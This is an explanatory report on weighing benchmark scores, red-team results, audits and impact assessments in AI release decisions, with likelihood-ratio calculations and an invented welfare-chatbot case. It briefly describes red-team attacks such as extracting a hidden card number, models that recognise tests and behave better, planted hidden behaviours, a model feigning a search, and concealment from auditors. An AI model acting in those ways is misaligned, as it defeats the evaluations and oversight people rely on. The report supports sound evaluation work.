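# Combining red-team results, audits, impact assessments and benchmarks into one deployment decision

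## The release decision and the four kinds of evidence

A deployment decision is the choice to release an AI system, release it with limits, delay it or refuse it. Companies make this decision when they release a new language model, and so do the hospitals, banks and public bodies that buy systems from them. The decision-maker may have four kinds of report. A benchmark report gives the system's score on a fixed set of test items, scored the same way for every system. A red-team report describes a deliberate search, by people or programs, for ways to make the system fail or cause harm. An audit report gives the opinion of a party that examined the system against stated criteria and did not build it. An impact assessment is a structured account of who the system could affect, how severe and how likely the effects are, and what the organisation will do about them.

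Someone has to decide whether to release a system even though the four kinds of evidence often conflict. A system can score well on a benchmark but fail when a determined red-teamer tests it. An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its own procedures while the impact assessment lists a harm that those procedures never covered.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks, companies and governments rely partly on model tests to make highly consequential release decisions. Yet there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that the risk is acceptable. Much of the published guidance explains how to produce one kind of evidence well. For example, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers how to select, run and debug automated tests. This best-practice document from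 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, does not cover red teaming or how to interpret results.

### What each kind takes in and puts out

A benchmark uses a list of prompts or tasks and a scoring rule to produce a rate, such as 87% of questions correct or 3 harmful answers in 1,000. The evaluator sends every item to the system and grades each answer, often with a second language model as the grader. Because the items and scoring stay the same, evaluators can compare rates between systems and between versions of one system.

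The meaning of the rate depends on the test items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they test, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. A system whose training data included the test items may score higher than it would on unseen ones. Automatic grading also leads evaluators to measure qualities that a machine can score easily, which may not be the ones they care about. Some frontier systems can now recognise a test and change their behaviour in response, which affects red teaming as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this problem for further research.

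Red teaming requires access to the system and depends on the attackers' ingenuity. Unlike a benchmark, a red-team attack can change in response to each answer the system gives. The exercise produces demonstrated failures, each recorded as a prompt or sequence of steps, the harmful output that followed, and ideally whether the same steps produce the failure again. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. It finds that most exercises on generative AI follow four steps: the organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results to fix the faults and test later models.

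In a public red-teaming exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, more than 2,200 participants attacked eight language models with 21 fixed goals, such as getting the model to disclose a hidden credit card number. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that judges accepted about half of all submissions as successful, and that more than a thousand extracted the card number. The exercise proved that these failures exist and recorded how to trigger them, but the success rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary customers would meet them, because the participants were trying to cause them. Some participants doubted that the exercise counted as red teaming, because the organisers had fixed the goals in advance and so ruled out unexpected discoveries.

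A red team may also report a clean result, meaning that no harmful output appeared in the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions against assuming that this means the risk is low, because what a team finds depends on its members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds they attempt and the tools the model can use. How much a clean result should change anyone's opinion can be partly calculated, and Kaur (2026) gives formulas for this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

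An audit checks records, interviews and often the system itself against a set of criteria, and gives an opinion on whether the system or the organisation conforms to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a qualified party reviewing an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, then giving assurance that its statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. This work combines verification, which confirms specific claims such as a stated figure for training compute, with evaluation, which measures or analyses the system and the organisation behind it. Audits are graded by how much the auditor could see and how much they had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around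 it. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it stays valid.

Some sources use "audit" more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes internal reviews, and *Audit Cards* (2025) applies the term to any formalised evaluation of a model by an organisation, which may be a benchmark or a red-team exercise. The narrower sense is more useful for a release decision, because it takes an outsider to report credibly on how the builders produced the rest of the evidence.

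An impact assessment starts from the people. It takes in a description of how and where an organisation will use the system, plus knowledge of those on the receiving end, and puts out a list of possible harms with their severity, their likelihood and the planned countermeasures. *Article 27*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets out the contents of one legal version, the fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. The assessor describes:

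- the process in which the system will operate, and how long and how often it will run;
- the groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- the steps to take if harm occurs, including complaint mechanisms.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assigns this duty to developers, but the article assigns it to deployers, including public bodies and private firms that provide public services. Deployers are better placed to carry it out because they know who will depend on the system. The international standard, ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), has separate headings for the geographical area and languages of use, for directly affected parties, and for system failures and foreseeable misuse. An assessor can fill in most of these headings without running the system, and the list may include harms that nobody has yet observed.

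| Evidence | Takes in | Puts out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Fixed test items and a scoring rule | A rate | Behaviour on anything unlike the items |
| Red teaming | Access, and people or programs that attack the system | A demonstrated failure, or a clean result | How often the failure occurs in ordinary use |
| Audit | Records, interviews, the system, stated criteria | An opinion on conformity | Hazards that the criteria omit |
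| Impact assessment | The plan of use and knowledge of the people it affects | A list of possible harms with their severity | Whether this system causes them |

### Findings without a common unit

Nobody can add the four kinds of evidence together as they stand, because each takes a different form. They are a rate, a demonstrated failure with no denominator, an auditor's opinion (yes, no or yes with reservations), and a severity measured in euros, injuries or months of lost income.

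Even a single step of the process can produce evidence in several formats. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for AI developers, applies to the most advanced models and commits signatories to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. In the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the chapter, the examples of an adequate estimate include a single word such as "critical", a pairing of "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range beside a range of damage in euros. Results from a single method can also be hard to combine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments that give some people access to an AI tool and withhold it from others, argues that policymakers cannot aggregate findings from studies with different definitions,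 outcome measures and analytical approaches.

Two findings can be weighed against each other only if they concern the same hazard, meaning the same way the system could harm someone. Suppose a bank's chatbot produces offensive language on 1 of 5,000 benchmark prompts, and a red team gets it to disclose another customer's address. These are separate hazards, so the low rate of offensive language doesn't make the disclosure less serious. A manager who lets one finding offset the other has judged the relative importance of insults and privacy, perhaps without noticing. If the 5,000 prompts had instead tested for disclosure of addresses and produced none, the two findings would concern the same hazard, and the manager would have to work out how both can be true.

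Evaluators therefore need to sort the findings by hazard before weighing them. The *Safety & Security Chapter* takes this approach. Its signatories judge whether each identified systemic risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is acceptable, adding a safety margin for uncertainty about the tests and safeguards. Sorting works only if the hazard is clearly defined. Friedler and colleagues observe that red teaming works well where everyone can agree that a flaw has occurred, as with a leaked card number, and badly for a contested quality such as fairness.

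Findings about the same hazard can still come from different test conditions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends that evaluation reports document the system version, the environment, the task, how the behaviour was elicited, the success criteria and the assumptions that connect the test to the risk. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether conflicting findings reflect a real disagreement or tests of different versions.

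### The range of decisions

The decision has more than two possible outcomes. A full release gives all intended users all the functions. A staged release begins with some users, places or functions and widens as evidence comes in; the *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the example of limiting access to vetted users, then expanding it based on monitoring. A developer can also release the system with the hazardous functions removed or made inaccessible. Delay holds the system back for repair or further testing. Refusal means the organisation will not use this system for this purpose.

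Company policies already use much of this range. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which compares developers' safety frameworks, Meta's rules are to release a model with mitigations if its risk is "moderate", withhold it if the risk is "high", and stop development if the risk is "critical". For systems in its middle category, the South Korean company Naver either limits access to authorised users or withholds the system until further safety measures are in place, depending on the use. Release need not be final. A developer that offers a model through its own online service keeps more options for responding to harm, and the European code includes withdrawal and recall among the measures for a model whose risk turns out to be unacceptable.

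Each option depends on different evidence. A staged release is useful only if the operator can detect harm among early users. Removing a function helps if the failure occurs in that function and users cannot reach it another way. Delay deprives people of the system's benefits in the meantime, so there should be a repair or a test that could change the decision.

### An invented case: the benefits assistant

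In this invented example, a city is deciding whether to release a chatbot that advises residents on welfare benefits. The hazard is that wrong advice could make a claimant lose a payment, for instance if the chatbot gives the wrong deadline and the claim lapses.

The assistant gave no such advice on any of the 520 prompts in the city's benchmark. Three independent red-team campaigns followed. The two conducted in English found nothing, but the third, conducted in a second language, found steps that repeatedly produced the same wrong advice.

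An outside auditor confirmed that the version under test is the one the city would release. The auditor also found that all 520 benchmark prompts were in English, and that the city deletes its complaint logs after seven days. According to the impact assessment, 4% of claimants write in the second language, and a lost payment amounts to a month's income.

The reports all concern one hazard but cover different parts of it. The 520 clean answers are direct evidence only about English. The third campaign showed that the failure can occur in the second language, but not how often it would occur in ordinary conversations. Of every 1,000 claimants, 40 write in that language, and a single wrong answer could leave any of them without money for a month. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) notes that most testing is still done only in English, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*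 lists multilingual safety benchmarks as a research priority.

The city has all the options described above. A full release would give the assistant to every claimant, including those 40 in every 1,000. A staged release could begin in one district, but because complaint logs are kept for only a week, staff might never learn that a claimant there had lost a payment. The city could switch off the second language, which would block the known route to the failure but also deny the service to claimants who use that language, unless they tried it in English. It could delay the launch, repair the fault and run a new benchmark in the second language. Or it could refuse the assistant and leave residents with the advice they get today, whose error rate is not in any of the four reports.

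## How much a benchmark or red-team result can prove

The city in the invented case can use elementary probability to calculate how much the 520 clean answers from its benchmark should change its opinion of the assistant. The result depends on how common the harm would be if the assistant were unsafe. If the harm would be rare, a few hundred clean answers should change the city's opinion very little.

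### Odds and likelihood ratios

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. If an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is unsafe, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A 50% chance means even odds, or 1.

A test result changes the odds through its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the system is unsafe than if it is acceptable. The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

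posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the official's odds that the system is unsafe before seeing the result, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Suppose an unsafe system would pass a certain test 30% of the time and an acceptable one 90% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.9, or one third. An official who started with odds of 0.25 should finish with odds of 0.083, or about an 8% chance that the system is unsafe. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however much work went into the test.

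Kaur applies this rule to benchmarks and red teaming. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and rests on a result that James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published in a medical journal in 1983. Kaur assumes the harm rates because developers have published few real ones. The work comes from a security company's laboratory, APIsec Research Labs, but anyone can check the formulas with a calculator, and recalculating the main figures confirms them.

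### A clean benchmark result

The harm rate is the share of prompts on which a system gives a harmful answer. The calculation needs two of them: p_u, the rate if the system is unsafe, and p_s, the rate if it is acceptable. A system with harm rate p answers one prompt harmlessly with probability 1 − p. If the prompts are independent, it answers all n of them harmlessly with probability (1 − p)^n. Dividing this probability for an unsafe system by the same probability for an acceptable one gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

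[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

Kaur mostly sets p_s at half of p_u, because a 50% reduction in harm is the most common claim of improvement in safety reports. Suppose an unsafe benefits assistant would give the harmful advice on 1 prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. The city's 520 clean answers have a ratio of (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77. An official who put the chance that the assistant was unsafe at 20% should lower it to 16%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5% instead, the ratio would be 0.073 and the official's estimate should fall from 20% to below 2%.

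An unsafe system often passes a short test when the harm is rare. An assistant that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure, compared with 0.5% for one that fails on 1 in 100.

Kaur's formulas give the following values when the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate:

| Harm rate if unsafe | Ratio for 0 failures in 520 | Ratio for 1 failure in 520 | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
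|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.073 | 0.15 | 458 |
| 0.2% | 0.59 | 1.19 | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 | 46,049 |

A benchmark needs about ten times as many prompts for each tenfold fall in the harm rate. Kaur assumes that an evaluator could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent prompts. With that limit, a clean benchmark result cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For such harms, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. A more sensitive scoring rule can help, because a grader that also flags borderline answers has more events to count.

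These sample sizes also depend heavily on which failure rate counts as acceptable. With the unsafe rate set at 1%, a tenfold shift takes 230 prompts if an acceptable system never fails, 458 if the acceptable rate is 0.5%, and about 2,280 if it is 0.9%. An evaluator who reports a likelihood ratio therefore has to state both rates.

A simpler calculation, the rule of three, needs neither. It finds the highest harm rate at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 520 prompts the answer is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, so the city can say with 95% confidence that the assistant's harm rate on prompts like these is no higher.

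The bound is valid for any number of prompts, but it may not be low enough to be useful. If the assistant answered 10,000 such questions a month, a rate of 0.57% would mean 57 pieces of harmful advice. Very low bounds require very large tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same rule to ordinary software and finds that showing a failure rate of at most one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure.

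### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Suppose the benchmark had produced one harmful answer in 520. The probability of exactly one failure is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1), so the likelihood ratio is:

(p_u/p_s) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n−1)

When the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate, the first factor is 2 and the second is below 1, so a single failure can at most double the odds that the system is unsafe. The increase is limited because acceptable systems are assumed to fail sometimes too.

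At a harm rate of 0.1%, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, because it multiplies the odds by 1.54 while a clean result divides them by 1.30. At about 0.13% the two are equally strong, each changing the odds by a factor of 1.41. Above that rate, a clean result is stronger.

If an unsafe system's harm rate is above about 0.27%, one failure in 520 prompts lowers the odds that the system is unsafe. An unsafe system with a 1% harm rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three, so a single failure fits the acceptable system better. Kaur's text notes this reversal, but the table shows the size of each shift without its direction. A reader could easily take the entry for one failure at a 1% rate as evidence that the system is unsafe.

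All of this concerns how often a system fails, but a failure that testers can reproduce is also evidence that the system can produce the harmful output at all. Kaur gives this evidence a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the testing procedure reports a failure that isn't real. If ε is 5%, the ratio is 20. A clean result has a ratio close to 1, because a system capable of a very rare failure would usually pass too. The 20 isn't comparable to the benchmark's 0.77, which concerns how often the system fails. Whether the system can produce the output at all matters more when a single occurrence would be a disaster.

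### Similar prompts and unrepresentative prompts

The formulas assume independent prompts, but benchmark designers often write a few dozen templates and vary the wording. A system that handles one version of a question will probably handle the others, so the later versions add little information. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ measures how closely results from the same template agree. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

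If the city's 520 prompts came from 52 templates with ten versions each, and ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9. The benchmark would be equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, and the rule of three would give a bound of about 1.1% instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats a bound calculated this way as a rough guide and recommends modeling the clustering statistically for the reported figure.

Real evaluations show effects of this size and larger. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses from eight model variants given the same 350 prompts under three conditions. The responses were statistically equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the published margins of error were roughly 2.3 times too narrow. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) used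 software to group attack prompts by meaning and found that the usual methods overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The study tested only two small models, but the clustering comes from the prompts, so it would also be present with larger models.

Prompts that are unlike real use are a more serious problem, and adding more of them doesn't fix it. A clean result on one population of prompts puts no limit on the harm rate in another unless there is reason to think the two are linked. The city's benchmark is entirely in English, so its 0.57% bound doesn't apply to the second language. Even among similar questions, a score covers only the ones asked. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across all questions like them. Estimates of the second kind need a larger margin of error, so some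 pairs of models that differ clearly on the first measure may not differ clearly on the second.

Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. The benchmark prompts had a textual similarity of about 0.18 to each other and about 0.06 to the real questions. This shows only that the prompts differ from ordinary use, as their designers intended. They may resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

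In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether replaying real conversations predicts a new model's behaviour after release better than prompts chosen for difficulty do. They removed the last answer from real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a replacement, and compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. In the 13 cases where the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change 12 times. OpenAI's set of difficult prompts did so 7 times, about as often as chance would.

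The replay method also has large errors. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 publicly shared chats, which are available to outsiders who can't see private conversations. Its predictions were within a factor of about three on average for the three newest models, but the errors were some 37 times larger for failures connected with tool use and long tasks.

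Evaluators may also be able to avoid testing huge samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) replaced the yes-or-no result for each prompt with the probability that the prompt produces the harmful output. A prompt that produces no harmful output in one try may still produce it once in 10,000 tries, and evaluators can detect this from the model's internal probabilities. The researchers fitted a line to the ten riskiest prompts in a test set to estimate how the highest risk grows with the number of prompts, then extended it to much larger numbers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

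This gets more information from each prompt than Kaur's formulas assume, so their limits don't apply to it. But the forecast assumes that the line continues beyond the data and that the test prompts come from the same population as real ones, so it would not have helped the city with the second language.

### What a red-team campaign is worth

An attack success rate, the share of attacks or attack goals that succeed, is the wrong measure of how much a red team's result proves because it leaves out how well the same team would have done against an acceptable system. Kaur's general formula uses both q_1, the chance that a red-team procedure produces the harm in an unsafe system, and q_0, the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. If n independent repetitions all fail to produce the harm, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q_1)/(1 − q_0)]^n.

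Kaur illustrates the formula with invented rates. One team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it attacks a system and finds nothing, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that result. Another team also succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems, but it succeeds against 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because it can make almost any chatbot misbehave eventually. One clean result from this team has a ratio of two thirds, and even five in a row reduce the odds that a system is unsafe by less than one clean result from the first team. A caption in the paper wrongly puts the difference between those five results and that one at two orders of magnitude, when they are almost equal.

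By the same reasoning, a successful attack has a likelihood ratio of q_1/q_0, which is 9 for the selective team and 1.06 for the other. The other team's successes are therefore almost no evidence that a system is worse than an acceptable one.

The number n counts whole campaigns. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial, because the messages depend on each other. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no information shared between the trials. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting each message as a separate trial.

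For AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps, how much a clean result proves also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start the agent at the beginning of each step ten times, and all 40 attempts fail. If any failure in real use would send the agent back to the start of the task, testers can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent would keep the steps it has already completed, they can be equally confident of that limit for only 10 attempts.

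If a task has four steps and each succeeds with probability p, an agent's chance of finishing in B attempts is roughly B × p^4 when failures erase all progress and (B × p)^4/24 when they erase none. The second estimate grows much faster with B. Both estimates assume that the agent does no better in real use than from the testers' prepared starting points, and testers cannot verify that assumption from the test alone.

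To estimate q_1, a red team needs a reference model that is known to have the fault, much as a laboratory checks a medical test on a sample that contains the disease. The team runs repeated campaigns against this model and records how often it finds the fault. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this rate, and without it nobody can tell how much evidence a clean campaign provides. The rate for acceptable systems, q_0, is harder to measure because the team has to find a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. If the team can only set an upper limit on q_0, using that limit in the formula gives a cautious estimate. A clean result is also weaker evidence if the model recognises a test and behaves better during it, because the success rate on the reference model then overstates the team's chance of finding the fault.

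Reference models have become easier to obtain. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models that have planted hidden behaviours. How often an investigator finds a behaviour depends heavily on how the developers planted it, so a success rate measured on an easy model may not hold for a harder one. The planted behaviour may also be weaker than its label suggests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested whether 13 of these models showed the planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so a red team that misses the behaviour in one of the other six may have missed only a weak one.

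The city has never run its red teams against a reference model, so it cannot calculate a ratio for any of its three campaigns. If the teams had success rates of 90% and 10%, each clean campaign would have a ratio of one ninth for the assistant's behaviour in English, and the successful campaign would have a ratio of 9 for the assistant's behaviour in the second language. Multiplying such ratios requires further assumptions, including that the results are independent.

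### Comparing attack success rates

Developers often use attack success rates to claim that one system is safer than another, or that a new version is safer than the old one. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these comparisons are unsound. They say that for a comparison to be sound, the rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each rate must measure its own quantity accurately.

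Published work often fails the first condition because researchers count success differently. One study reported that its new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older attack on 31%. The new attack had 392 tries at each request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the older attack had one try. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each harmful request to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with no special technique, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best specialised attack in an earlier study of that model had scored 88%, though with a different grader.

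Grading errors can break the second condition. If a grader catches a share T of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share F of the harmless ones, the measured rate is T × a + F × (1 − a), where a is the true rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both produce harmful answers half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The second system looks safer only because the grader makes different mistakes on it. These rates would result if the grader caught 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flagged 30% of its harmless ones, but caught 76% and wrongly flagged 16% for the second.

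Grading errors also affect clean results. If the city's grader missed half of all harmful answers, the 0.57% bound would apply only to the harmful answers it could detect, and the bound on the true rate would be about 1.15%.

The prompts can also be poorly chosen. A widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about tips for using adult dating apps, which no provider's policy would plausibly forbid a model to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of the set's ten prompts on political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high attack success rate on such prompts may only mean that the model is being helpful.

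Even with sound prompts and grading, detecting small differences requires large samples. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance would be 23%.

None of this undermines red teaming meant to show that a failure can happen, such as the city's third campaign. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude such work from their criticism because a demonstrated failure is useful even without a failure rate.

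### The threshold for release

A likelihood ratio shows how far to move the odds that a system is unsafe, but a decision-maker still has to choose how low those odds must be before release. That choice depends on the loss ratio L, which is the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from holding back an acceptable one.

Let P be the probability that the system is unsafe, given the evidence, and count the cost of holding back an acceptable system as 1. The expected cost of release is then P × L, and the expected cost of holding back is 1 − P. Release has the lower expected cost when P × L is less than 1 − P, which means that the posterior odds, P/(1 − P), are below 1/L. Because the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the evidence is strong enough when:

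likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × prior odds)

Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds. For this regulator, the ratio must be 0.01 or lower. A clean benchmark needs 915 prompts to reach that if the harm rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Suppose the city considers an unsafe release 20 times as bad as a needless delay and uses the official's prior odds of 0.25. To justify release, it needs a likelihood ratio of at most 1/(20 × 0.25), or 0.2, but its benchmark gave 0.77. Reaching 0.2 at the assumed harm rates would take 3,217 clean, independent prompts, about six times as many as it has, and they would still cover only English.

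The formula's weak point is the prior odds, which no test in the calculation supplies. With a loss ratio of 100 and a harm rate of 1%, an official who starts from even odds needs 915 clean prompts, while a colleague who starts from odds of 1 to 99 needs two. They agree about the losses and the test, and the formula cannot determine whose prior is better. But it does show that they disagree about the prior, so they can argue about that directly.

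The rule also compares only release and delay, so a staged release would need its own loss values. Kaur does not settle how to combine such figures with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can apply these formulas only if developers publish the counts. In a preliminary review of nine developer disclosures, Kaur found only one measured outcome reported with exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. None of the nine included the information about related prompts needed to correct the sample size. The documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so the review doesn't cover the system cards for today's models.

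Exact counts can still leave the important rate unknown. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. From those numbers, Kaur calculates a 95% confidence range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can lead to such a response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the important rate is the share of responses that are harmful, and readers can't calculate it from the card.

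## What audits and impact assessments contribute

To apply Kaur's rule for release, a decision-maker needs two things that no benchmark or red team can supply. The first is confidence that the testers used the version the organisation will release and reported every failure. The second is a loss ratio, which depends on who the system could hurt and how badly. One approach is to use an audit to judge how far to trust the tests, and an impact assessment to judge how strong the tests have to be, without treating either as further evidence for or against release.

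A good starting point is to treat audits as checks on the other evidence and impact assessments as a way to set the amount of testing. This explains why averaging an auditor's opinion with a benchmark score makes little sense. But some audits hardly examine the other evidence, and the score from Canada's official impact assessment doesn't affect the amount of testing.

### How doubt and stakes change the calculation

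Suppose there is a probability u that a red-team report would have come out clean whatever the system was like, perhaps because the team attacked the wrong version or a manager removed the failures. Otherwise the campaign works like Kaur's selective team, which finds nothing in 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of acceptable ones. The likelihood ratio of a clean report is then:

[u + (1 − u) × 0.1] / [u + (1 − u) × 0.9]

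The ratio is 0.11 with no doubt about the report, 0.21 with a 10% doubt and 0.40 with a 30% doubt. The city in the invented case needed a ratio of 0.2 or lower, so a 10% doubt would be enough to make the result miss that threshold. Better testing can't remove the effect of this doubt, because even a perfect test, which every acceptable system passes and every unsafe one fails, has a ratio of u if its report is open to the same doubt. An audit that cut the doubt from 10% to 1% would lower the ratio from 0.21 to 0.12, even though it added no facts about the assistant's behaviour.

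The impact assessment affects the ratio that the rule requires. If the city concluded from it that an unsafe release was 100 times as bad as a needless delay, instead of 20 times, the required ratio would fall from 0.2 to 0.04. At the harm rates assumed earlier, the city would then need 6,433 clean benchmark prompts instead of 3,217.

Auditors do not report a value for u, and the figures above are invented. A reader has to judge u from how the auditors worked.

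### What gives an audit its weight

An audit's scope limits what it can show. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, describes a spectrum of scopes from broad to narrow. An exploratory inquiry looks for any harm the system might cause. A structured inquiry works through a set list of harms, a focused one examines a single harm or procedural requirement, and a specific one applies one defined metric or threshold. Narrow findings are the easiest to act on, because they can trigger a repair or keep a product off the market, but Bogen warns against pursuing them at the expense of broader inquiry.

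An audit can be right about the part it covered but wrong about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer usually runs many versions of a model at once, including previews for partners, versions adapted for one customer and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The auditor may have seen only the safest of them. A model may also refuse harmful requests in an ordinary chat but help with them once a developer connects it to other software and lets it work through long tasks.

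An audit's weight also depends on the auditor's access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the system's workings, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access opens up the whole model. Auditors may also see material outside the model, such as training data, logs, internal documents and versions with the safeguards removed. Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and method in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

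| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors can examine | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Outputs of several versions, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy | Any deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents |
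| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, test logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, relevant staff and safety decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
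| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware, sites visited at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and counted the research organisation METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. The two highest levels were not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

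The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for a release decision. AAL-1 auditors largely take the company's statements at face value, so their opinion does little to rule out a selective report. AAL-2 auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, read the release checklists and ask staff how decisions are made in practice. An audit must reach at least AAL-2 to do much of the job that the simple division gives it.

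An assessor's independence is separate from their access. Bogen ranks independence as low, medium or high according to who controls which systems the assessor examines, which questions they ask and whether they publish the findings. An in-house team ranks low but may see everything, while an outsider with complete freedom may see only the public product. In practice, independence and access can conflict. Evaluators of frontier models depend on the developer's goodwill for access, so an evaluator who wants to test the next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one.

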